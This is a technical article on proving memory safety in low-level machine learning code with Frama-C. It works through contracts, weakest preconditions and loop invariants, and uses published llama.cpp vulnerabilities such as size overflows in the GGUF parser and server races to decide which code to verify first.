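# Deductive verification of memory safety in low-level machine learning software

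## Memory errors in machine learning software and what a proof can rule out

Deductive verification of memory safety uses mathematical proof to show that a program reads and writes only memory that is allocated, in bounds and still live. People mostly write machine learning models in Python, which checks every list index as it runs, but the arithmetic runs in C, C++ and CUDA (Nvidia's extension of C++ for graphics processors), where a wrong index reads or writes whatever lies at the resulting address. To verify this lower-level code, an engineer writes a specification for it, a tool derives logical statements from the code and the specification, and a second tool tries to prove them. A finished proof covers every input that the specification allows.

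### What runs beneath a model

ezyang (2019), in *PyTorch internals*, follows a call to `torch.add` downwards through PyTorch, one of the main machine learning frameworks. Binding code first turns the Python arguments into C++ objects. A dispatcher picks an implementation by device (processor or GPU) and memory layout, a further choice depends on the type of the elements, and only then does control reach the numerical kernel, a small, heavily optimised routine that computes one operation. PyTorch has since replaced parts of that machinery, but the division of labour remains. In PyTorch's *CONTRIBUTING.md*, the guide for contributors, the C++ tensor library has one directory for kernels that use special processor instructions and another for CUDA kernels. Debian's source archive, which hosts the guide with version 2.6, counts 1,278,832 lines of Python in the package, against 900,322 of C++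 and 82,710 of C.

Other projects have almost no Python. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, is written in plain C and C++ without dependencies, according to its *README.md*, and has its own CUDA kernels and a built-in server. Debian's listing for ggml, the tensor library underneath it, shows 128,987 lines of C++, 45,176 of C and 1,591 of Python. These programs also need a parser for model files, which users may have downloaded from strangers. *Challenging GPU Dominance* (2025) explains that the GGUF files llama.cpp reads hold both the weights and the type of the model, and that llama.cpp uses this information to build its graph of operations at load time.

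The serving software on top accepts requests, groups them into batches and manages the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the model reuses from one word to the next. Only part of it is native code. GitHub's statistics for one copy of the vLLM serving engine give 88.0% Python, 6.4% CUDA and 3.9% C++. The split between Python and native code can also change, which changes where memory errors can occur. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes how Alibaba's engine began with a Python service layer that added 10 to 20 milliseconds to each model invocation on some early workloads. Since June 2025 the engine has kept the logic of each model in Python and PyTorch, and batching, scheduling and cache management in C++.

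### Tensors, and how an access goes wrong

Nearly all of this code handles tensors. A tensor is a multi-dimensional array of numbers in a block of memory (its storage), together with a few integers that describe how to read the block. The shape gives the extent of each dimension. The stride of a dimension is the number of elements to skip when the index in that dimension goes up by one, and the offset is the place in the block where the tensor starts. An element with indices i₁, …, i_d therefore lies at position

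offset + i₁·s₁ + … + i_d·s_d

where s₁, …, s_d are the strides. ezyang's example is the two-by-two tensor with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and strides 2 and 1. Element [1, 0] lies at position 1·2 + 0·1 = 2, counting from zero, and the number there is 3. To take out the first column, PyTorch copies nothing. It creates a new tensor over the same storage with one dimension and stride 2.

If no stride is negative and no extent is zero, the largest storage position a tensor uses is offset + (n₁ − 1)·s₁ + … + (n_d − 1)·s_d, where the n's are the extents and the s's are the strides. Every access is in bounds if this position is less than the number of elements in storage. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.as_strided*, which builds a tensor from a shape, strides and offset chosen by the caller, gives an example with nine elements of storage, shape (2, 2), strides (1, 2) and offset 1. The largest position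 is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is in bounds. With offset 6 it would be 9, one past the end, and PyTorch would raise an error.

A numerical kernel often has no such check. It receives a raw pointer and some integers, and its safety depends on what earlier layers have established about them. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in PyTorch's EmbeddingBag operator. The Python interface documents how many dimensions the operator's two inputs may have, but the C++ implementation failed to enforce the rule, so inconsistent tensors could pass through. Analysing either language alone misses the bug, because the rule is documented in Python and the consequence of breaking it occurs in C++.

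An out-of-bounds access reads or writes outside the allocated block of memory. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) prints a short Python program that asks PyTorch's adaptive average pooling for an output of 1 by 67,108,607 on each of 40 channels, about 2.7 billion elements in total. The paper lists this operator among those with an out-of-bounds write, which it traces to flawed boundary checks in the CUDA kernel. PyTorch raised no error for the write. A use after free is an access through a pointer to a block that the program has already released and that may now belong to another tensor. A null dereference is an access through the null pointer, which C's allocation function returns when it can't supply the memory.

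All of these errors are undefined behaviour in C, which means the language standard prescribes no result. The program may crash or carry on with corrupt data, and attackers look for such errors.

Many bad accesses begin with integer arithmetic, where C treats signed and unsigned overflow differently. Signed overflow is undefined behaviour, so adding one to the largest 32-bit `int`, 2³¹ − 1, is an error in the same class as a bad pointer. Unsigned arithmetic wraps around, which means that C reduces the result modulo a power of two and does not treat this as an error. Suppose a program computes the number of elements of a 65,536 by 65,537 tensor in a 32-bit unsigned integer. The true product is 2³² + 65,536, but the stored result is 65,536, and the program allocates room for only that many elements. All of this is legal C until a loop over the true shape writes past the end of the block, perhaps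 in another file. A verifier that looks only for undefined behaviour will therefore accept the multiplication, and whether it catches the later write depends on what the specification requires of the block's size. *The Dogged Pursuit of Bug-Free C Programs*, an overview of the C analysis platform Frama-C, mentions that one of the platform's analysers can treat unsigned wraparound as an error too, since programmers seldom want it.

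### Contracts and weakest preconditions

A specification for a C function usually takes the form of a contract. It consists of a precondition, which callers must guarantee, a postcondition, which the function guarantees in return, and a list of the memory that the function may change. *The Dogged Pursuit* uses a function that replaces a number by its absolute value. In ACSL, the language in which Frama-C users write contracts as comments, it looks roughly like this:

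```c
/*@ requires \valid(p) && *p > INT_MIN;
    assigns  *p;
    ensures  *p == (\old(*p) < 0 ? -\old(*p) : \old(*p)); */
void pabs(int *p) { if (*p < 0) *p = -(*p); }
```

The second half of the precondition excludes −2³¹ because an `int` cannot hold 2³¹, so the negation would overflow. The `assigns` line lets a caller conclude that all its other variables are unchanged. Verification proceeds function by function. The proof of `pabs` assumes the precondition, which must be proved at each call. The proof of the caller can then use the postcondition without examining the body of `pabs`.

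Logicians write the same idea as a Hoare triple, named after Tony Hoare. The triple {P} S {Q} means that if condition P holds before program S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Termination needs a separate proof. The triple {x ≥ 0} x = x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is true of mathematical integers, but in C the addition overflows if x is the largest `int`, which is undefined behaviour. Proofs of memory safety therefore use a stricter reading of the triple, in which S must also run without undefined behaviour.

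The standard way to check a triple is to work backwards from Q. Given S and Q, the tool computes the weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition on the starting state from which S runs safely and ends with Q true. The remaining step is to prove that P implies this condition. This implication is called a proof obligation, and it is a logical statement that no longer contains the program.

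For an assignment the rule is substitution: the weakest precondition of x = e with respect to Q is Q with e written in place of x. Take an array `a` of n elements, with i and n both of type `int`:

```c
i = i + 1;
a[i] = 0;
```

The second line is safe exactly when 0 ≤ i < n. Replacing i with i + 1 gives the condition that must hold before the first line, 0 ≤ i + 1 < n, which is the same as −1 ≤ i < n − 1. The substitution works because the new i has the value that i + 1 had before. The addition must also not overflow, but this condition already rules out overflow, because i + 1 is below n and n is an `int`.

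A conditional has two routes through it, and each must be safe under its own assumption. The weakest precondition of "if b then S₁ else S₂" is that b implies the weakest precondition of S₁, and not-b implies that of S₂. Here is a programmer's attempt to make an index safe:

```c
if (i >= n) i = n - 1;
a[i] = 0;
```

If i ≥ n, the clamp on the first line sets i to n − 1, and the access is safe only if 0 ≤ n − 1 < n, which means n ≥ 1. If i < n, i is unchanged, and the access is safe only if i ≥ 0. The access is therefore safe exactly when n ≥ 1 and i ≥ 0. The clamp handles an index that is too large, but it does not handle a negative one, and for an empty tensor it produces the index −1. The calculation reveals both gaps without any need to run the code.

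### Why loops need an invariant

Backward substitution works one statement at a time, so a loop would need one round of it for every pass, and the number of passes is usually unknown until the program runs. The way out is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop and after each pass. By induction it then holds at the end, however many passes there were. This loop clears the first column of a matrix with n rows and two columns, in an array `a` of 2n elements:

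```c
for (int i = 0, j = 0; i < n; i++, j += 2)
    a[j] = 0;
```

The loop invariant i ≥ 0 and j = 2i is enough to prove that the write stays in bounds. It holds at the start because 0 = 2·0, and each pass preserves it because j + 2 = 2(i + 1). Inside the loop 0 ≤ i ≤ n − 1, so 0 ≤ j ≤ 2n − 2, which is in bounds. The weaker condition 0 ≤ j ≤ 2n is also true, but it is not enough for the proof. Even combined with i < n, it does not exclude j = 2n inside the loop, where the write would fall one past the end. It also does not guarantee that the same condition holds after the next pass, since j + 2 might exceed 2n.

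The remaining proof obligation is to show that j fits in an `int`. The loop increases j to 2n after the last write, so the precondition must limit n to at most 1,073,741,823.

A person had to come up with the invariant j = 2i. *VerifyThis 2019* (Dross, Furia and colleagues, 2020), a report on a contest in which thirteen teams verified small algorithms in 90-minute sessions, notes that correctness proofs usually require the participants to supply invariants or interactive proof commands. The contest opened with a tutorial on Frama-C. Its first example was a C function that swaps two pointers, and even there a complete proof is "not entirely trivial" because it must show that no undefined behaviour occurs.

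### What the solver returns

Most obligations go to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides many formulas about integers, arrays and other data types. The solver usually searches for values that make the obligation false.

If the solver establishes that no counterexample exists, it has proved the obligation for all values. The proof is only as reliable as the specification and the tools, which an audit of the finished proof examines.

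The solver may refute an obligation by finding values that make it false, even when the code is correct. For the column loop with the weak invariant, a solver could return n = 1, i = 0, j = 2. These values satisfy all the annotations and put the write out of bounds, but the real loop never reaches them. The fault is in the invariant, which doesn't exclude them. After a refutation, the user therefore needs to check the code, the precondition, and the annotations on loops and called functions.

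The solver may also run out of time or return "unknown". This often happens with formulas that combine multiplication with statements about all elements of an array. The user learns nothing about the code and has to add intermediate assertions, split the obligation, or move it to a proof assistant, a system in which people write proofs by hand and a small program checks them. How often the solver fails depends on the code. *The Dogged Pursuit* cites an avionics project in which Frama-C proved 98.5% of 3,315 C functions and only 2.3% of functions needed interactive work. On GPU code, *KernelArmor* (2026), which checks memory and thread safety in CUDA, established safety for only 84 of 740 programs, reported potential bugs in 582 and was inconclusive on 74. Most of those 740 came from a benchmark of machine-generated kernels, so the proportions do not carry over to mature libraries.

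### Testing, bounded checking and proof

A test shows that one input gave an acceptable result on one machine, but it can pass despite a memory error because a stray write need not cause a crash. Fuzzing runs very many generated inputs. Li and colleagues encoded the parameter rules of 13 operators as constraints, had a solver generate some 52,000 test cases in each four-hour run against PyTorch, and over the whole project found 13 unknown bugs in three frameworks. Seven were bad memory accesses, five of which were silent and visible only under a special memory checker. Fuzzing still cannot rule out errors for parameters the fuzzer did not try. Bounded model checking covers all executions up to a fixed number of loop passes or a fixed input size. For the column loop, checking every n up to 1,000 would settle those cases but miss the overflow at n = 1,073,741,824. The deductive proof covers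 every n, and an attempt without the limit on n fails until someone writes the limit down. Unlike the other methods, it requires a contract and an invariant. *Frama-C User Manual* (Correnson, Cuoq and colleagues, 2024) similarly explains that heuristic bug-finders miss some errors and so cannot prove that a program has none, whereas Frama-C aims to report every place where a run-time error can happen.

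### Safe code, correct code and a well-behaved model

A memory-safe routine can still compute the wrong result. A matrix multiplication routine that ignores its inputs and fills the output with zeros is memory-safe if it writes only within the bounds of the output. A version of `pabs` with an empty body is also memory-safe.

Functional correctness is the stronger claim that the code computes what it should, so proving it needs a specification of the intended result. For the column loop, the proof would need a postcondition that the whole column is zero and a further loop invariant that a[2k] = 0 for every k with 0 ≤ k < i. The two kinds of bug also differ in practice. When Li and colleagues ran an older fuzzer, NNSmith, on PyTorch for comparison, it reported nearly 300 bugs per run, mostly numerical mismatches rather than memory errors.

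A proof of memory safety does not show that a model behaves well. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which a numerical kernel handles only as numbers in an array. A stray write can harm that behaviour by corrupting the weights or intermediate results, and the proof rules out this cause. But the same verified multiplication routine can run both a model that gives dangerous advice and one that declines to give it.

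## Choosing the code to verify: where memory bugs have been found

To verify a function, someone has to write a contract and usually a loop invariant, and ggml alone has about 174,000 lines of C and C++. An engineer therefore has to choose where to start, and the memory bugs already found are a good guide. llama.cpp has a long public record of them, and most have a CVE number, which identifies a security flaw in a shared public catalogue. These bugs also matter outside the project because many other programs run models through its code, including Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All (Tokarev and Itach, 2026, *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*).

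### Sizes that wrap around

A GGUF file has a header that lists the model's tensors with their shapes and types. llama.cpp uses this information to calculate how much memory to allocate and how far to read, so whoever made the file controls the inputs to those calculations. In July 2025, the open-source vulnerability database OSV reported an integer overflow in the parser function `gguf_init_from_file_impl` (*CVE-2025-53630*, 2025). The overflow could lead to reads and writes outside a heap block. The developers fixed it in one commit.

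That fix missed part of the function. Eight months later, *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database, described a second overflow in the same place. It again produced a block that was too small, and the parser wrote at least 528 bytes of data from the file past the block's end. Vulners' *CVE-2026-27940 llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow* gives the advisory's title, which locates the fault in the calculation of the variable `mem_size`.

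A programmer who fixes the line named in a bug report can easily miss the same mistake elsewhere in the function. A verifier generates obligations for the whole function on every run, so a proof of the repaired version should have failed while the second overflow remained. As with any unsigned size that wraps around, the proof would fail at the later write, and only if the contracts of the functions that allocate memory and read files state the sizes involved.

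The function `ggml_nbytes`, which returns the number of bytes a tensor occupies, had a similar fault. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), certain tensor dimensions made it return far too small a number, for example 4 megabytes instead of exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). llama.cpp validated memory sizes, but the check used the wrong number and let the tensor through. A fault in `ggml_nbytes` affects every check that relies on it, so one short proof that the function is correct supports many callers.

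Severity scores are little help in choosing between such functions. GCVE lists the `ggml_nbytes` fault at 7.8 out of 10, as a local attack that needs some user action, presumably because someone has to load the file. The 2025 parser overflow scores 8.9 under a newer version of the scoring system, as a network attack that needs no user action, although the bad numbers arrive in a GGUF file in both cases.

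### Checks that compare the wrong numbers

A length check can also fail because C converts the length to another type. In CVE-2025-49847, the cause was a narrowing cast, which converts a number to a type with fewer bits. Suppose the length is 2³¹ + 10, stored as a 64-bit unsigned integer. This is too large for a 32-bit `int`, so common compilers keep only the lowest 32 bits, which represent −2³¹ + 10. The check passes because this negative number is smaller than any buffer size. If the copy then uses the original 64-bit length, it writes about two gigabytes.

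CVE-2025-52566 is a sign error in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model processes. C makes such errors easy because, when a program compares an `int` with an unsigned integer of the same width, C first converts the `int` to unsigned. −1 becomes 4,294,967,295, so a test for whether −1 is less than an unsigned 1 is false. Every prompt passes text to the tokenizer, so this kind of fault can occur without anyone loading a suspicious model.

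Numbers in a request can also corrupt memory. llama.cpp's server accepts a parameter `n_discard` but did not check that it was non-negative, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-21869 llama.cpp has Out-of-bounds Write in llama-server*. The missing condition is one line of ACSL, `requires n_discard >= 0`. Once a function's contract includes it, the proof of the calling code fails until the server rejects negative values.

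Enginsight's *CVE-2026-43628* describes a related fault in a sampler, the component that picks the next token from the model's probabilities. An extreme value of one setting made a calculation underflow, so the sampler read memory before the start of its buffer. The server could crash for every connected user, or keep running with garbage in the token probabilities, which would change what the model writes.

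`llama_batch_init` shows how a missing contract can leave it unclear whether a function or its callers should check the inputs. The function allocates the arrays that hold a batch of tokens, and NVD's *CVE-2026-43627 Detail* describes unchecked multiplications in its allocation sizes. Tokarev and Itach reported this in July 2025. By their account, the project closed the report in January 2026 without a fix, and the fault was still there on 1 June 2026. They advise programs that call the function to validate the inputs themselves. A contract could require this by putting upper bounds on the parameters in the precondition, so that every caller has to prove it respects them, or it could omit those bounds and leave the body to check the multiplications and report failure. llama.cpp's C interface has many outside callers who never run a verifier, which favours the check in the body.

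### Saved state and other untrusted structures

llama.cpp can save the key-value cache to a file and restore it later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a heap overflow in the function that restores it, `state_read_data()`. The function multiplies a cell count by another quantity to get the number of bytes to write. The product can overflow, or it can be correct but larger than the tensor that receives the data. A check for overflow alone would leave the latter case open. One obligation covers both: the number of bytes, computed in exact integers, must not exceed the size of the destination. An attacker needs write access to the directory of saved states, which makes the fault harder to reach than one in the GGUF parser. INCIBE lists corrupted model weights among the possible results.

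A neighbouring function had a validation fault that involved no arithmetic error. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43630*, the program uses a sequence number from a saved file as an array index without comparing it with the array's length. An oversized number causes a read past the end of the array, which leaks heap data into the server's logs.

Some memory bugs occur in code that has a bounds check but can skip it. llama.cpp has a backend that runs computations for another machine, and Vulners' *CVE-2026-34159 llama.cpp* reports that this backend skipped all bounds validation of a received tensor when one field was zero. A test suite could exercise the validation thoroughly without ever setting that field to zero. A weakest-precondition calculation covers both branches of the conditional, so the unchecked branch would produce an unprovable obligation.

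*Security Advisory* (2026), an unnamed poster's message to the oss-security mailing list on 15 May 2026, reports six more findings about GGUF parsers. The poster published them the day they found them, and the message has no CVE numbers and no reply from the maintainers, so it is weaker evidence than the catalogued flaws. The most serious claim is that rounding file positions up to a multiple of the alignment value can overflow on 32-bit systems, because the parser checks that the value is a power of two but sets no upper limit. The poster also objects that the parser implicitly converts a 64-bit count to another integer type, and that it turns a number from the file into a type code without checking its range.

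Another item on the list is a possible division by zero when a type's block size is zero. Whether that can happen depends on earlier checks. A proof would settle this, since the verifier has to show that the divisor is non-zero at that line on every path. The other two items fall outside such a proof. One is that the limits of 1 GB on strings and about a billion elements on arrays are, in the poster's view, too high. A file within these limits could exhaust the machine's memory without any out-of-bounds access. The other is that the Python reader sets no limit on the number of dimensions, although the C++ parser rejects more than four.

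### Faults of lifetime and timing

Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, presented ten llama.cpp flaws in connection with DEF CON 34, a security conference in August 2026. For the four in `llama_batch_init`, the sampler and the two state-restore functions, the proof obligation is an ordinary statement about integers and array lengths. At least three of the others are different, because the program accesses or releases memory in a way that is wrong regardless of any index.

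One of these three is in a wrapper for Android apps. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-43622*, the wrapper allocated a batch with C's `malloc` and released it with C++'s `delete`. C++ requires the release to match the allocation, and a mismatch can corrupt the allocator's records. A contract could require that the block came from the matching allocator, but obligations about overflow and bounds do not cover this rule.

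The other two are in the server and share a cause. An operator can set the server to unload the model after a period without requests. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) describe a request arriving just as the server goes to sleep. A worker thread checks that the server is awake, releases the lock and starts to process the request. The main thread then frees the model, including the vocabulary, and the worker uses its old pointer to the vocabulary.

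Each thread behaves correctly when it runs alone, so a proof that follows one thread's statements in order could succeed for each function and miss the fault. To rule out the fault, the specification would have to state which thread may free the model and when, and the proof would have to cover every order in which the threads can run. Tokarev and Itach date the sleep feature to December 2025, so a proof of the server completed before then would have needed new work. When they checked on 1 June 2026, the project had not yet patched five of the ten faults, including both server faults.

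Tokarev and Itach also describe a race in the older Android wrapper, in which one thread could free the context while another was computing with it, because the wrapper's lock did not cover both operations. The project replaced this code in December 2025, but they call the fault only partly patched because the new native code shares its pointers between threads without a lock and relies on the Kotlin layer to make calls one at a time.

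### How common memory faults are

Security advisories show where memory faults occur, but not how common they are among all bugs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a count in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*. They randomly sampled closed bug reports from the public repositories of llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM up to 1 December 2024, and classified 929 bugs by hand. Faulty functionality, such as wrong algorithms and misused interfaces, caused 41% of the bugs, incompatible hardware or software versions 29%, and configuration problems 23%.

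None of the study's 28 categories of root cause is specifically for memory faults. The nearest are incorrect release of resources, with 4 cases, and numerical issues, with 17. The numerical group mixes overflow with division by zero and rounding, and the example given is a program that mistook microseconds for seconds. Together the two categories make up about 2% of the sample, but this is not an estimate of how common memory faults are. Some of the 21 cases have nothing to do with memory, and out-of-bounds accesses may be hidden among the 53 mismatched tensor shapes or the 184 wrong algorithm implementations. Crashes were 65% of all symptoms, but they do not measure memory faults either, since many occurred during installation, in one case because of a missing header file. The sample also comes from public issues, whereas researchers often report security flaws privately first. The study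 does support the narrower conclusion that most of the bugs users report would remain after a complete proof of memory safety.

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that looks for faults that arise when several requests overlap. It sends sequences of valid requests to vLLM and SGLang, another serving engine, and varies their timing. The paper reports 15 vulnerabilities, 10 of which the developers confirmed. Its breakdown by class covers 13: seven cases of corrupted or badly isolated state, four of extreme slowness and two of crashes or hangs. It has no class for out-of-bounds accesses or uses after free. GRIEF monitors response times, outputs and cache events, so it would have missed a stray read that changed none of these.

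The seven state faults show how a memory-safe program can still mix up its users' data. In one, a request reused stale entries of the key-value cache from another request. Zhao and colleagues asked a model to add 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. It answered 87 when the request ran alone, but 63 in all ten trials when it ran alongside the triggering request, leaving out the 24. Ruling out such a fault requires a functional specification stating that a request may reuse a cache entry only if the entry was computed from the same text under the same settings.

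The slow responses and one of the crashes have even less to do with memory safety. In vLLM, a single client limited to one running request at a time raised other users' median wait for a first token from 12.1 milliseconds to 18.8 seconds, and after 16 such tokens the others received none. The SGLang crash came from an assertion that failed when the scheduler's list of loaded adapters (small add-ons to a model) no longer matched the real one. Logic errors in Python scheduling code belong in the same category, because the fault is in what the program is written to do.

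The record of memory bugs in llama.cpp also does not apply directly to other projects. vLLM is mostly Python, so its memory errors are more likely to be in the native libraries it calls. Li and colleagues' fuzzing found out-of-bounds writes in the kernels of one such library, PyTorch. Nvidia's Triton inference server is largely C++ and takes requests from the network, so its own advisories need to be reviewed for bugs in request handling.

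### Ranking the candidates

Three questions help to decide which code to verify first. The first is whether untrusted data reaches the code, since an attacker can then look for an input that breaks it. The second is how large the code is, since the labour grows with the number of functions and loops. The third is whether a person can state the code's safety in a sentence or two, since a long specification is easy to get wrong and hard to review. The table applies these questions to the parts of an inference engine.

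| Code | Does untrusted data reach it? | Is it small? | Can its safety be stated briefly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size calculations, such as `ggml_nbytes` | Yes, through tensor shapes in model files | Yes, a few lines each | Yes: the result is the true size, or the function reports failure |
| GGUF parser | Yes, the whole file | Fairly, several hundred lines in one file | Yes: each block has room for what the parser writes into it, and each index is in range |
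| Restoring saved state | Only from someone who can write to the directory | Yes | Yes: the bytes written fit in the destination |
| Request parameters, tokenizer and sampler | Yes, with every request | Mixed | For parameters, yes; for the tokenizer's loops, less so |
| Numerical kernels | Indirectly, through shapes and strides | Each one is, but there are many versions | Yes, if callers guarantee the shapes |
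| Server sleep and shutdown | Yes, through the timing of requests | No | No: it depends on every order in which threads can run |

The size calculations and the parser are the first candidates for verification. The estimate of the parser's length is based on the oss-security message, whose findings in the C++ parser all lie within the first 703 lines of `gguf.cpp`. Repairing these functions by hand may not be enough, even though they are short. In `gguf_init_from_file_impl`, a repair prompted by a published flaw left another overflow in place for eight months. The proof also has to cover the callers that use the result of `ggml_nbytes`, because a caller that ignores a reported failure can still allocate too little memory.

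Kernels rank lower because their inputs have usually passed through other code first, and a verified parser will already have rejected impossible shapes. There is also less evidence about kernel bugs, though the shortage of advisories may reflect where security researchers have looked, since they have good reason to start with model files and network requests. Liu and colleagues attribute 16% of the sampled llama.cpp bugs to its operators, which the developers write by hand in C++ for each type of hardware, but the study does not separate memory errors from wrong results. A team that loads only models it trained itself could reasonably put kernels ahead of the parser, since its parser receives no hostile input.

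## Turning C code into proof obligations: the size of a tensor

A size calculation is short enough to follow through every stage of Frama-C, from the C text to the solver's answer. A tensor's size in bytes follows from the formula for its largest storage position, with strides counted in bytes and the element size in place of the offset:

element size + (n₁ − 1)·s₁ + … + (n_d − 1)·s_d

CVE-2026-33298, the fault in `ggml_nbytes`, was an error in a calculation of a tensor's size. Real code usually works in 64 bits, where the numbers that overflow are too long to follow comfortably. The version below keeps sizes in 16 bits, which hold 0 to 65,535, and handles two dimensions so that it needs no loop:

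```c
typedef unsigned short size16;

size16 nbytes(size16 elt, size16 n0, size16 n1,
              size16 s0, size16 s1)
{
    size16 total = elt;
    total = total + (n0 - 1u) * s0;
    total = total + (n1 - 1u) * s1;
    return total;
}
```

For a tensor with 4-byte elements, extents 16 and 1025, and strides of 4 and 64 bytes, the first addition gives 4 + 15·4 = 64. The second adds 1024·64 = 65,536, so the true size is 65,600 bytes. Sixteen-bit arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 65,536, so the function returns 64. A program that allocates 64 bytes has room for only one of the tensor's 1,025 sixteen-element rows.

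### Preparing the source

Frama-C's *user manual 33.0 Arsenic* describes how the platform prepares a program for analysis. It runs a preprocessor, by default GCC's, to expand macros and include headers. It then parses, type-checks and links the C files together with their ACSL annotations. Finally it normalises the code, which means that it rewrites the program into a more uniform one with the same meaning, and the option `-print` displays the result. In the normalised version of the last addition, the conversions that C performs silently become visible. It looks roughly like this:

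```c
total = (size16)((unsigned int)total
        + ((unsigned int)n1 - 1U) * (unsigned int)s1);
```

C widens small integers before it calculates with them. The addition therefore takes place in 32 bits, where 65,600 fits, and the cast back to `size16` loses the value. In code that uses a 64-bit `size_t` throughout, C does not widen the operands, so the multiplication or the addition itself wraps around. The choice of checks depends on whether the value is lost in a cast or in the arithmetic.

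Two settings determine which program the proof is about. One is `-machdep`, which sets the sizes of the C types and defaults to 64-bit x86. The product of two `signed long` values must stay below 2³¹ on 32-bit x86 but below 2⁶³ on 64-bit x86, so a project that also ships a 32-bit build needs a second run. The other is the list of preprocessor flags, which matters because a macro can switch between two versions of a function. The build tool CMake can record each file's flags in `compile_commands.json`, and Frama-C can read them from there, so an engineer doesn't have to copy them by hand and risk proving the wrong version.

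### The checks that RTE inserts

The next stage is a plug-in called RTE (runtime error). *RTE Runtime Error Annotation Generation* (Herrmann, Signoles and Blanchard, 2026) explains that the plug-in writes an ACSL assertion before each operation that could go wrong. Before `1 / ux` it inserts `ux != 0`, and before a write through a pointer `p` it inserts `\valid(p)`, which holds if the program may read and write the location `p` points to. Another plug-in has to prove these assertions. RTE covers only some of the undefined behaviours listed in the C standard, and omits, for example, reads through a pointer of an incompatible type.

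With the default settings, RTE inserts no assertions into `nbytes`. The function has no pointers or divisions, and all its arithmetic is unsigned, which C defines for every input. The cast to `size16` is also well defined. A complete run with the default checks would therefore find no fault in `nbytes`, even though it returns 64 for a tensor of 65,600 bytes.

Version 33.0 of Frama-C, released in July 2026, has a separate option for each kind of integer loss:

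| Option | What it covers | Default | In `nbytes`, if every parameter is at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-warn-signed-overflow` | Signed results outside the range of their type | On | Nothing to check |
| `-warn-unsigned-overflow` | Unsigned additions, subtractions and multiplications that wrap around | Off | Adds assertions, all of them true |
| `-warn-signed-downcast` | Casts to a signed type that cannot hold the value | Off | Nothing to check |
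| `-warn-unsigned-downcast` | Casts to an unsigned type that cannot hold the value | Off | Adds the assertion that fails |

Turning on `-warn-unsigned-overflow` alone isn't enough for this function. The largest value the 32-bit expression can reach is 65,535 + 65,534·65,535 = 4,294,836,225, which is below 2³², so the 32-bit arithmetic never wraps and every assertion the option adds is true. With `size_t`, the overflow option catches the fault, but the unsigned downcast option has nothing to check. Size code therefore needs both options, as well as `-warn-signed-downcast`, which covers the kind of cast behind CVE-2025-49847, where a long length became a negative `int`.

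The overflow option also ignores left shifts, so it checks a byte count computed as `n * 4` for wraparound but not one computed as `n << 2`. Rewriting the shift as a multiplication adds the check.

With the downcast option on, RTE puts this assertion in front of the last addition (the version that Frama-C prints has more casts in it):

```c
/*@ assert rte: unsigned_downcast:
      total + (n1 - 1) * s1 <= 65535; */
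```

Arithmetic inside an annotation uses unbounded integers, so the left-hand side is 65,600 for the example, and the assertion is false.

One reason to leave such checks off by default is that some code, such as hash functions, wraps around on purpose and would fail them. An engineer can verify such functions in a separate run. But Herrmann and colleagues point out that most solvers work much better with ordinary arithmetic than with arithmetic modulo a power of two, so the check can make the other proofs easier where the code does not rely on wraparound.

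### What WP calculates

WP, the plug-in named after the weakest precondition, turns the annotated function into proof obligations by working backwards from each annotation to the start of the function, as in the calculation for the clamped index. Unlike plain substitution, WP gives each successive value of a variable its own name and states how the names are related, so the size of the obligations grows in proportion to the length of the program. Plain substitution copies everything after a conditional into both of its branches, which doubles the formula at each `if` and would multiply it by about a million after twenty in a row.

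Call the value of `total` after the first addition total₁, and let the precondition require every parameter to be at least 1. The obligation for the assertion above is then:

for all integers elt, n0, n1, s0, s1 from 1 to 65,535,
if total₁ = elt + (n0 − 1)·s0 and total₁ ≤ 65,535,
then total₁ + (n1 − 1)·s1 ≤ 65,535.

The condition total₁ ≤ 65,535 comes from the assertion that RTE inserted before the first addition. Once WP has generated an obligation for an assertion, it assumes the assertion holds in the code that follows. The example satisfies both conditions, with total₁ = 64, and makes the conclusion false, so no solver can prove this obligation, whatever its time limit.

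*WP Plug-in Manual* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2026) explains that the integer options not only add assertions but also determine how WP translates C arithmetic. By default, WP translates an unsigned 32-bit addition as addition modulo 2³². When the engineer forbids unsigned overflow, WP uses ordinary addition and relies on a separate proof that no overflow occurs. It treats casts in the same way. If someone turns on `-warn-unsigned-downcast` but forgets to run RTE, WP could prove that `nbytes` returns the true size, 65,600, even though the C function still returns 64. WP prints the warning "Missing RTE guards" in such cases.

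The option `-wp-rte` makes WP run RTE first, but it doesn't turn on the missing integer checks. In the source code of version 31.0, which is in OCaml's *package frama-c*, the entry for unsigned overflow follows Frama-C's own setting, and that setting is off by default. A suitable command for size code is therefore:

```
frama-c -wp -wp-rte -warn-unsigned-overflow
        -warn-unsigned-downcast -warn-signed-downcast
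        -wp-prover alt-ergo,z3,cvc5 nbytes.c
```

### Solvers and the report

Each obligation first goes through Qed, a simplifier inside WP. Qed rewrites formulas into a standard form, so that (1 + x) − 1 + x becomes 2x, and uses known equalities to replace variables. This alone settles many obligations. WP passes the rest to Why3, a platform that runs different solvers on the same obligation. By default, WP uses only Alt-Ergo, with a limit of two seconds per obligation. If the command names several solvers, as above, the others stop once one succeeds.

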